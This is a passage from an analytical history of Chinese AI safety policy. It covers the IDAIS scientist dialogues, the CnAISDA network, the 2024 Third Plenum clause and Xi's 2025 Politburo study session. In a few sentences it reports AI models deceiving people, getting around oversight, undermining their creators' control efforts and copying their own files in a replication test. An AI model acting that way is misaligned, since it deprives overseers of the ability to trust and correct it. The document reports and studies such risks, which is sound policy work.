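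The second proposal introduced early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model might cross a red line or come close to it. CnAISDA later adopted them. For example, a model that copied its own files to another computer in a test, but couldn't yet run the copy without human help, would be close enough to the red line on replication to need much stricter checks. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe, and governments could forbid further training until independent experts approved it.

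China's premier, Li Qiang, used similar language at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that he called for AI to be an international public good. But he was talking about access to the technology itself, especially for developing countries, so this doesn't suggest that he had accepted Xue's argument about safety.

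### The Shanghai Consensus and Hinton's meetings

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from July 22 to 25, 2025, just before that conference. Earlier statements had described loss of control as a danger from future systems. The "Shanghai Consensus" adds that some existing AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported cases of their models deceiving people or getting around oversight. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had described the evidence for catastrophic risks as growing but still inconclusive.

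The signatories made three requests:

- Developers of frontier AI should have to give assurances of safety, based on rigorous testing before release and monitoring before and after it.
- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards.
- Governments and companies should invest in AI that is safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safety measures to a finished system.

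Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu all signed, but Zeng is not on the list. Two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed an IDAIS statement for the first time: Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying, who leads work on AI governance in the industry alliance. They may matter more for policy than another professor would, because CAICT helps write the standards that Chinese companies follow.

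The scientists again met senior officials and presented their statement. Geoffrey Hinton, apparently on his first visit to China, also had two official meetings of his own that month. Before the conference, he joined Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft's Craig Mundie in meeting Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

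Chen talked about combining innovation with safety governance, according to the readout. Hinton told Long that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably also raised loss of control with the officials, since he spoke about it at length in public, but neither readout lists the specific risks discussed. Concordia AI's chief executive took part in the dialogue and signed the consensus, so the organization isn't a detached observer.

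These meetings show that a leading foreign scientist could meet a member of the Politburo and that Yao could attend, but not that either scientist changed anything. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same week, with proposals for emergency response, shared safety testing and more research on interpretability. Parts of the plan resemble the scientists' requests, but its drafters had probably finished most of it before Hinton arrived.

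### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. This time the group concentrated on misuse. The declaration's full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026), predicts that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It expects similar but slower progress in biology, where AI systems already outperform experts with doctorates on some tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

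The scientists asked the United States and China in particular to take responsibility for coordination. They wanted governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test frontier models, and require laboratories that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to set these in a legal compact rather than rely only on voluntary promises.

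Delays matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese, which makes this an awkward request for Chinese signatories. It suggests that Yao and Zhang were willing to ask for things their own country's industry might not like.

The London statement mentions loss of control only as one of the wider risks to come. It also says that some frontier systems can now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. If so, AI was already close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks two years after the scientists drew it, and governments still had no agreed way to enforce it.

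### Rival bids for a Chinese safety institute

At Bletchley in 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The British one planned to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues write that some of China's leading AI thinkers then became interested in a Chinese counterpart, which would give them a formal way to take part in the institutes' discussions.

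The first public sign of a Chinese AI safety institute came at BAAI's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists said they liked the idea after comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July the Third Plenum decision called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as a sign that the leadership might treat frontier safety as a priority.

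Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In a September speech at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes. He later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing.

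The name on Zeng's slide is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA eventually took, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. Either the founders had already chosen the name five months before the launch, or they took it from Zeng. But CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its most prominent champion is Fu, while Zeng is one of its experts. It is unclear how Tsinghua came to have the leading role.

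Meanwhile, the foreign institutes had formed an international network without China. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes CnAISDA as a way for China to take part in the network's discussions. China was late to set up an institute, since ten jurisdictions had launched theirs by February 2025.

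CnAISDA's founders chose a network of existing institutions over a new agency. The network could include all the rival institutions, so the government didn't have to pick one, and it committed the government to very little. Canada, France and India had made similar choices. But CnAISDA didn't get the money and staff that a new agency would have needed.

The association's members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the industry ministry, is a more surprising member because it had played only a small part in international AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be there either to provide administrative support or to represent the interests of industry among members more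 focused on safety.

### What Fu, Yao and Xue contributed

CnAISDA appeared in public at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Xue's Institute for AI International Governance hosted the event with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

Fu was CnAISDA's public voice, although its website doesn't mention her. She told the audience in Paris that the association was China's equivalent of a safety institute, and repeated this in an article for the South China Morning Post. Her career as a diplomat made her a natural choice. Her centre at Tsinghua, CISS, says it had held 14 dialogues on AI with Brookings by June 2026.

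In the same article, Fu argued that open-source AI can be safer than the closed systems of leading Western companies because outsiders can find its faults more easily. This contradicted Bengio's warning that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu had by then signed two IDAIS statements with Bengio, so she evidently shared his worry about extreme risks but did not accept a remedy that would have hurt Chinese developers.

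Yao brought scientific prestige and the bluntest warnings. At the 2024 World AI Conference, he told a Chinese audience that people were creating a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue contributed his standing as a State Council adviser and his experience drafting governance principles. Singer and colleagues suggest that the Tsinghua figures could form a secretariat if CnAISDA creates one.

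### The launch text and its sources

The organisers handed out a document at the Paris event with six proposals for international cooperation. Several passages follow the IDAIS statements closely:

| Subject | IDAIS | CnAISDA's launch text |
|---|---|---|
| Work of safety institutes | "testing, research and standards-setting" (Venice) | "evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
| Scientific agreement | "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "further build scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (from the Chinese) |
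| Signs of danger | "set early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "set early warning thresholds" |
| Dangerous models | "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models" (from the Chinese) |

The wording is close enough to show that the drafters used the IDAIS statements, unsurprisingly, since the same people were behind both. Unlike IDAIS, a private group of scientists, CnAISDA claimed to represent China, so the scientists had got some of their own wording into a text with a degree of government backing.

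The launch text leaves out most of their stronger demands, including compulsory registration, safety cases, independent audits, an emergency shutdown and a fixed share of spending. It makes the United Nations the central platform for governance, as Chinese diplomats prefer, and devotes one of its six proposals to helping developing countries.

The aim on thresholds is also weaker in Chinese. In English, CnAISDA aims to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans, but the Chinese text mentions only early warning (预警) of such systems. Setting a threshold means deciding in advance which capability is too dangerous and then measuring it, while an early warning could be any alert, such as a letter from a scientist. However, CnAISDA did name existential risk in both languages, which official Chinese texts had rarely done.

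### Influence on Xi, or a seat at the table

Singer, Elmgren and Guest based their 2025 study of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They found CnAISDA's leaders credible when they claimed government support, but couldn't establish the organization's exact relationship with the government. CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than a hundred full-time staff.

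They guessed that the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the Chinese economy, might be CnAISDA's sponsor. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under that commission, said publicly that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first such confirmation by an official. His statement fits the guess but doesn't establish that the support came from the commission.

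Singer and colleagues also found few signs that CnAISDA tested AI models within China. Its members CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have tested models for content the government dislikes and, in some cases, for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons. But CnAISDA has no evident power to make a company submit a model for testing.

The study makes two claims about CnAISDA's political importance that seem to conflict. It says Xi's remarks at the Politburo study session in April 2025 suggest the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking, but also that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

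The evidence for the diplomatic motive is better. CnAISDA launched abroad, its website was only in English, and it did little in China. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The claim of influence rests on timing and perhaps wording, since Xi's remarks came two months after the launch and dealt with related themes. Singer and colleagues infer the influence from the speech, not from the account of anyone who saw it drafted.

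Still, diplomacy can't easily explain everything CnAISDA said. France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have joined them with a similarly cautious agenda. CnAISDA probably talked about existential risk because its founders took it seriously, and officials at least didn't stop them.

Both claims could be true. Leaders may have supported CnAISDA for diplomatic reasons and given its experts a better platform at home as a side effect. But the experts already had good access before February 2025, so if they did influence Xi, they could have done it through their older positions, with little help from CnAISDA.

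Xi's later statements don't settle the matter. In July 2026 he used the term *shikong* (loss of control) in a speech at the World AI Conference. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. By then CnAISDA was seventeen months old, but Chinese models had also come much closer to the frontier, which gave leaders a separate reason to worry about what such models might do.

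### CnAISDA since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public event in China was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. None of the conference's main sessions had focused on safety before. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue spoke, as did an executive vice mayor of Shanghai. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated set of voluntary safety commitments by companies was also released at the plenary.

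The turnout was respectable for an organisation without its own staff, but the event was still only a conference session. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest judged in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA faced obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

CnAISDA doesn't seem to have absorbed all of its rivals either. Late in 2025 Zeng helped inaugurate another body with a similar name, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net, 2025). It began at a meeting of an alliance of scientific organisations from countries in China's Belt and Road programme, where Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chaired the ceremony. AIR Net is an international research network and CnAISDA is a national one, so they don't compete directly, but foreign institutes may be unsure which to contact.

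CnAISDA's members still do the testing. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. CnAISDA itself continued to convene people, and on July 18, 2026, during the World AI Conference, it held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua AIIG, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026). Fu's centre and Yao's institute at Tsinghua were among the co-hosts. The subject matches the first priority of the London statement, which Yao had signed three months earlier, so the scientists' dialogues were probably still shaping CnAISDA's agenda.

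CnAISDA may soon have less need to stand in for the state. In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to open talks on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS. If those talks turn to frontier risks, Chinese officials could seek technical advice through CnAISDA, or consult its experts directly while the association continues to hold conferences.

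## The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

In the summer of 2024, a twelve-character line of Party policy encouraged Chinese experts to compete for a national AI safety institute. The line comes from the Third Plenum decision, which the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted on July 18. The Committee holds several full meetings, or plenums, in each five-year term, and the third has traditionally dealt with economic reform. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the decision is 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures to be achieved by 2029. The line's inclusion meant that AI safety had moved a long way up the Party's agenda, but the drafters did not explain which dangers they had in mind or who had proposed the line.

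### The clause and its translations

- In Chinese: 建立人工智能安全监管制度
- In the official English: "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence"
- In Sheehan's more literal translation: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system"

A literal translation is stronger than the official English, which gives *jianguan* (监管) as "oversight." *Jianguan* is the ordinary word for how the Chinese state regulates banks and drug companies, by writing rules, inspecting them and punishing violations.

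The Party's own Institute of Party History and Literature, which produced the official English translation of the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), translated *anquan* in this clause as "safety". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the English versions of some earlier documents had used "security". Interpret: China's translation of *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a Party study guide, has "AI security regulatory system" instead. The official choice shows how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause, but Chinese officials work from the Chinese text, where *anquan* can mean either.

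### What its position implies

In the decision's official English text, the clause is in item 51, on "public security governance", in the part on national security. "Public security" here mostly means protecting people from disasters and accidents. The item covers emergency command, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety and biosecurity, then ends with a sentence on cybersecurity and AI.

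The decision addresses generative AI separately in item 40, in the part on culture. Just after a sentence about managing online public opinion, the Party promises to improve how it develops and manages the technology. Sheehan therefore says "with confidence" that the safety clause doesn't refer to chatbot content. He thinks the Party was considering large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

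The separation is good evidence for his view, because item 40 already dealt with controlling what chatbots write. But the clause could still refer to many different risks. Its place in a list with biosecurity would fit a terrorist using AI to design a virus, a software fault shutting down a power grid, or a system escaping its developers. It could also refer to a hacker stealing a model's data, because the same sentence covers cybersecurity.

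Xi also drew some attention to the clause when he presented the draft to the plenum. His *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee* mentions only two measures from item 51, emergency response and AI oversight, and leaves out food, drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. He may have been more worried about AI, or he may have mentioned it because it was new, as speakers naturally do when summarizing a long document. AI was the only subject in the item for which the Party promised to "institute" something, while the other measures would improve or strengthen what already existed.

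### How the Party drafted the decision

The Politburo decided in November 2023 to set up a drafting group. Xi led it, and his deputies were Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, all members of the Politburo's Standing Committee. On November 27 the Central Committee asked regions, departments and some individuals for their views on the plenum's agenda, and the group held its first meeting on December 8.

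On May 7, 2024, the draft went out for comment to readers including selected Party members, retired senior officials, the leaders of China's minor parties, and "relevant enterprises, scholars, and experts". They sent back 1,911 opinions and suggestions, and the group made 221 revisions. The Standing Committee reviewed drafts three times and the full Politburo twice.

Clarke and Guan (2024), in *Steady as Xi goes*, cite the analyst Neil Thomas's comparison with the Third Plenum decision of 2013, whose drafters received 2,564 suggestions and made 539 revisions. The ratio of revisions to suggestions fell from 21% in 2013 to 12% in 2024, which Thomas takes as a sign that Xi increasingly discourages internal debate. The ratio only approximates an acceptance rate, because one revision can satisfy several people who asked for the same thing. Still, the numbers of suggestions and revisions both fell,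 and an outside expert who wanted to add a clause in May 2024 probably had a worse chance than in 2013.

Nobody has said publicly who proposed the clause on AI. In his account, Xi doesn't credit anyone with it or name any of the scholars the Party consulted. It isn't clear whether the clause was in the May draft or was one of the 221 revisions. If it was a revision, one of the scholars may have suggested it that spring. If it was in the draft, they could only have supported it, and any expert influence must have come earlier.

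The clause is at least as likely to have come from officials. China Media Project traces the idea of a supervision system to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which came out before the drafting group existed. The CAC could also have proposed the clause. It had already got its own concerns into a Central Committee document in 2020, and its standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, less than two months after the plenum. The committee would have struggled to write the framework from scratch so quickly, so the CAC was probably already working on AI safety while the Party was drafting the decision.

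### What the official commentaries add

After a plenum, Party publishers issue study materials to tell officials how to understand the decision. In its answer to Question 97, the *100 Questions* guide gives three reasons why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety.

The first is the speed of progress. According to the guide, large models and generative AI have brought a breakthrough, and AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Sheehan mentions an "official explainer" that covers employment, privacy and international norms, which is very probably this guide. The State Council had already published an almost identical list of these risks in its AI development plan of July 2017, before ChatGPT existed and before Chinese scientists began to warn in public about runaway AI.

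The second reason is economic, and it contains the guide's best-known line, that officials should "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety" (摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长). "Extensive" (粗放) growth is a stock term in Chinese economics for crude, wasteful growth that relies on ever more labour, capital and materials. Without that context, the line sounds like a call to slow AI down. The guide rejects "development first, governance later" in favour of doing both at the same time, and it calls AI an important engine of high-quality growth. Companies should evidently keep building AI, while regulators look for the "loopholes or blind spots" in each innovation and deal with them promptly.

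The third reason is China's position in the world. The guide notes that the United States has set AI safety standards, the European Union has written regulations and Britain has held a summit. It says China should therefore show leadership and oppose attempts to keep AI technology within a closed group of countries.

The answer doesn't mention loss of control. Its closest statement is a warning that a disruptive technology may carry risks that are hard to predict.

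It is unclear how much authority the guide has. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Xi and other members of the Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. However, Interpret: China attributes the *100 Questions* to teams at two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department. The speaker may have meant a companion volume. The line about growth and safety is certainly approved Party language, but the evidence is too weak to attribute it to Xi himself.

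An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to the scientists' concerns. Sheehan reports that it stressed the potential risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and better technology for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". "Controllability" here describes the models themselves, so the writer almost certainly meant more than independence from foreign suppliers. State media published similar articles that year. In July the news agency Xinhua discussed AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. In November *People's Daily* gave a full page to three expert essays on AI oversight. One of them, about agents, warned that they could manipulate users' emotions and that many agents could interact unpredictably, as in a stock-market "flash crash".

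Newspaper articles carry much less authority than a study guide, however, and the official who would have to apply much of the policy had other priorities. On August 12 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, told Xinhua what the plenum meant for his agency. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, he first discussed developing Chinese models and computing power, then using AI in various industries, and then safety, which he planned to protect by developing standards.

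Some Chinese economists also saw the clause as a growth policy. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accept that regulation is needed to deal with AI's risks. They add that it would also remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of growth.

### Was Xi an "AI doomer"?

In August 2024 *The Economist* asked whether Xi was an "AI doomer", someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Its evidence was the plenum clause, the study guide's line about growth, and a letter Xi had sent to Andrew Yao in June. On this reading, Xi was listening to scientists like Yao, and the plenum was the clearest sign yet that he took their fears seriously. Sheehan makes a similar case more cautiously, pointing out that many of China's leading scientists were warning of extreme risks, that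 academics have a strong voice in Chinese policymaking, and that official statements on AI safety then became clearer and stronger.

The letter was a reply to Yao, who had written to Xi twenty years after returning to China. Xi praised his patriotism, teaching and research, and encouraged him to go on training talented scientists and to help China become self-reliant in technology. He did not mention the dangers of AI. Yao clearly had the leadership's favour, which can only have helped him to be heard, but the letter is weak evidence that Xi shared his fears.

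The dates are also a problem, because several of the events that people cite as signs of expert influence took place after the drafters had sent out their text. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), for example, appeared in a journal after that point, although Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin had first issued it with their co-authors in October 2023.

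| Date | Drafting of the decision | Warnings and diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | The Politburo decides to set up a drafting group | The same scientists issue an early version of their paper; China signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| December 2023 | The group holds its first meeting | |
| January 2024 | | Premier Li Qiang calls human control over AI a red line at Davos |
| March 2024 | | The International Dialogues on AI Safety meet in Beijing |
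| May 7, 2024 | The draft goes out for comment | |
| Later in May 2024 | | Chinese and American officials hold their first talks on AI; *Science* publishes the scientists' paper |
| June 2024 | | Xi writes to Yao |
| July 2024 | The Central Committee adopts the decision on July 18 | Earlier in the month, Yao calls for "provably safe" artificial general intelligence at the World AI Conference |

The scientists had made their argument well before May, so the dates don't rule out influence. But the letter and Yao's speech at the conference came so late that they could have affected the clause only through the last revisions, if at all. By January 2024, two months before the Beijing dialogue, China's premier was already using the language of human control when speaking abroad.

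The wording does not support the case either. The scientists wrote about frontier systems, red lines and loss of control, but the clause contains none of these terms. The Party would set up a supervision system for almost any industry it considered dangerous. Xi confirms that scholars and experts saw the draft, and Xue was an adviser to the State Council, but nobody has shown that Xue, Yao or Zhang commented on it. No participant in the drafting has publicly explained where the clause came from.

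The scientists did not all agree either. At the World AI Conference, Gao Wen, who had once lectured the Politburo on AI, described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, although he had helped write the alarming 2021 paper.

The clause can be explained without the scientists. Xi's "overall national security outlook" treats security as a single problem spanning many fields, and the Party can add fields as new technologies appear. The *100 Questions* guide lists sixteen, from politics and territory to outer space, the polar regions and biology. AI isn't on that list, but under question 97 the guide calls it an important part of the outlook and repeats Xi's 2018 formula that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. Clarke and Guan found little in the decision that was substantively new. In their view, it continues a habit of treating major policy areas as security matters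 to protect the Party's rule.

Singer and Sheehan (2025) suggest another cause in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They argue that Chinese AI policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China's leaders judge the country's technological position and economy. If so, a call for more oversight in a given year may be due more to the leaders' confidence than to their advisers.

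Existing security policy accounts well for the clause's vocabulary and the official explanation of it, but less well for its placement among public safety measures. China's binding rules on AI had until then dealt mostly with online content, and a simple extension of them would have belonged with generative AI in item 40. Somebody had come to see AI as a possible cause of disasters. Chinese scientists had been warning of this for at least a year, and their warnings may have reached the drafters. But the governments at the Bletchley summit had also warned of it, and the study guide mentions that summit but no Chinese scientist. The clause was most likely an extension of existing security policy, prompted by the rise of large models. The scientists may have helped officials to think of AI as a danger to public safety, though there is no direct evidence even for that.

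The label "doomer" fits Xi poorly, because China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States in AI as they were about the technology's risks. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

### What became of the clause

In January 2025 Concordia AI was sure that the government would implement the clause, but couldn't say how. The most ambitious way would have been a general AI law. In May 2024 the State Council's legislative plan had listed such a law as "under preparation". In July a senior official of the national legislature signalled that legislators would move slowly and preferred to apply existing rules flexibly, try out policies locally and pass smaller pieces of legislation. A top-level Party conference on law enforcement said in January 2025 that China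 needed to fill legal gaps in fields including AI.

Legal scholars were keener on an AI law than the legislature was. Two groups wrote complete model laws, one led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both took part in a symposium, *Artificial Intelligence Law* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), whose editors observed that most academics now wanted to speed up the legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

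In 2025 Zhou and Zhang Linghan published an article in *Science* with other legal experts and with staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argued for simpler and more consistent rules, possibly in a single AI law. They approved of China's practice of regulating AI services while exempting research and open-source models, but recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open models in ways that create "extreme risks". They also urged Chinese developers to provide better evidence of their safety measures. Supporters of an AI law have therefore brought frontier risk into the debate about it. As of October 2026, the government does not appear to have published its own draft.

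On October 28, 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017, adding an Article 20 on AI. The article says the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical rules, strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight, and promote the use of AI in cybersecurity. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, notes that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support, creates no new duties for developers and doesn't address any specific AI risk, not even AI-assisted cyberattacks. The plenum's idea of safety oversight is thus in national law, but Article 20 doesn't require companies to address frontier risk.

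The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030, includes a part on building a "Digital China". One chapter covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, another covers spreading digital and intelligent technology, and a third covers a "healthy and orderly" environment for development. Growth evidently comes first in this part of the plan, and the chapter titles are too general to show a concern with frontier risk.

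Such a concern soon appeared only in standards. In January 2025 TC260 circulated a list of AI safety standards that it might develop, including some on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. China Media Project calls this approach "small incisions" (小切口), in which regulators issue narrow standards and guidelines that they can change quickly, because they think a single comprehensive law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

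Official documents on AI safety don't always cover frontier risks. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies, a subject close to that of the item in the plenum decision that contains the clause. The guidelines set four levels of severity and require companies to prepare response teams, run drills, monitor their systems and report serious incidents to regulators. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but mention attacks that use AI only briefly and leave out loss of control. One example of an incident at the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The plenum decision had dealt with AI disasters and AI content separately, but the emergency guidelines group them together again.

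## The Politburo study session of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, nine months after the Third Plenum, the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening the development and supervision of artificial intelligence". Its only earlier session on AI, in October 2018, covered the technology's "current status and trends". The new topic included *jianguan*, the plenum's word for regulation. In his closing speech, Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Some analysts soon suggested that he had taken part of this language from the scientists around Xue Lan and CnAISDA. The wording matches less closely in Chinese than in English, and China's emergency planners had used most of the same vocabulary two months earlier.

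### How a study session works

The study sessions go back to 1986, when the justice minister asked a scholar from Renmin University to teach the central leaders about law, according to Zhengzhou Evening News (2014). Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, made them regular in December 2002. *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) describes them as part of an effort to "build a learning party". Under Xi, the Politburo has held them about every six weeks, according to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). They have been rarer lately. The AI session in April 2025 was the current Politburo's twentieth, and the Washington think tank CSIS dates the twenty-fifth to April 28, 2026.

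Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) reported from interviews with lecturers that senior leaders sometimes choose study session topics themselves. Otherwise, officials in the Party's General Office, which runs the leadership's daily business, pick from current issues and ask for approval. One of the lecturers, the rural policy researcher Zhao Shukai, got an unexpected phone call in the summer of 2006, four months before he was due to speak.

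The fullest account of how study sessions are prepared is a 2007 report in the Chinese magazine *Xiaokang*, which Osamu Tanaka (2007) summarised in Japanese. The relevant ministries set up working groups, which choose a lecturer and draft the lecture, usually over about three months, so the lecturer may not have written the text. Several groups may compete for the same session. The General Office and the Central Policy Research Office, the Party's in-house think tank, must then approve the final text.

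ChinaTalk adds that a lecturer may go through as many as three dress rehearsals. In a post translated by China Digital Times, a commentator on the social network Weibo relayed a lecturer's story that ministries checked the drafts and told the speakers what they could not say. The account is third-hand, but it fits the approval process that *Xiaokang* described.

A study session lasts two hours. In 2014 the usual pattern was two 40-minute lectures, half an hour of discussion and a closing speech by the general secretary, according to Tanaka's later overview of a Xinhua article. The Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* notes that lecturers explain the subject and often make "work recommendations". Xinhua then publishes a readout, which consists almost entirely of the general secretary's speech. The April 2025 readout has one sentence about the lecture and doesn't describe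 any of its recommendations.

Much of this detail dates from the Hu years or the start of Xi's rule, and the procedure may have changed. Xi had already begun to rely less on outside scholars by 2014. Of his first fifteen sessions, two were self-study and five had officials teaching one another.

Before the Politburo meets, the leaders' staff approve what the expert will say. ChinaTalk concludes that sessions mostly settle and publicize the leader's view of a developing subject and seldom introduce new policy. The intended audience is also much larger than the Politburo. The Center for Strategic Translation writes that the topics signal priorities to officials across the country. In May 2025, for example, the Beijing Institute of Technology's monthly study guide for all staff and students, *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), listed the AI readout third among twelve compulsory readings. An article by Gao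 Wen on seizing the "historic opportunity" of AI was optional.

A readout can still lead to new policy, because officials quote it when they write rules. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 blockchain guidance quoted a 2019 study session.

Some evidence suggests that lecturers matter more than this. Liu, a scholar who lectured in the Hu era, told China Daily (2007) that the leaders sometimes disagreed and that their debates could be quite vigorous. *Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011), published in the same newspaper, said that lecturers' views influence national policy "to some degree". China Daily is state media and had a reason to make the leadership look open-minded. But even a scholar who only confirms a policy line in the meeting has spent months working with officials beforehand, and probably had a better chance to persuade someone then than in front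 of the Politburo.

### The risk passages of 2018 and 2025

The 2018 text below comes from DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The 2025 text comes from CSET and from CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese and English side by side.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "potential risks" that officials should analyse and prevent | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
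| Rules | Research on legal, ethical and social issues; laws, institutions and ethics for AI's "healthy development" | Faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethics |
| Machinery | None | Systems for technical monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response |
| Aim | AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same formula, now usually translated "safe, reliable and controllable" |
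| Position | Two sentences near the end of a paragraph on public services | A paragraph of its own |

Xi's remarks were new in two ways. First, he called AI's risks and challenges "unprecedented". Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #20*, found no earlier case of the Chinese government describing them that way, and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the main study of CnAISDA, called the remark Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then. Second, Xi listed three functions for the system of supervision, which the plenum had asked for without saying what it would do.

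Xi said in one sentence that AI brought both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. The Chinese terms differ slightly, with 前所未有 ("never existed before") for the opportunities and 前所未遇 ("never met before") for the risks. A risk can be unfamiliar without being enormous, so the term could cover deepfakes as well as a system that escapes its developers.

The readout doesn't mention any particular danger either. In a forum of specialists that DigiChina convened the following week, Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She pointed out that the text didn't refer to generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence. In the same forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it was plausible that the session had covered frontier risks, though this was unconfirmed.

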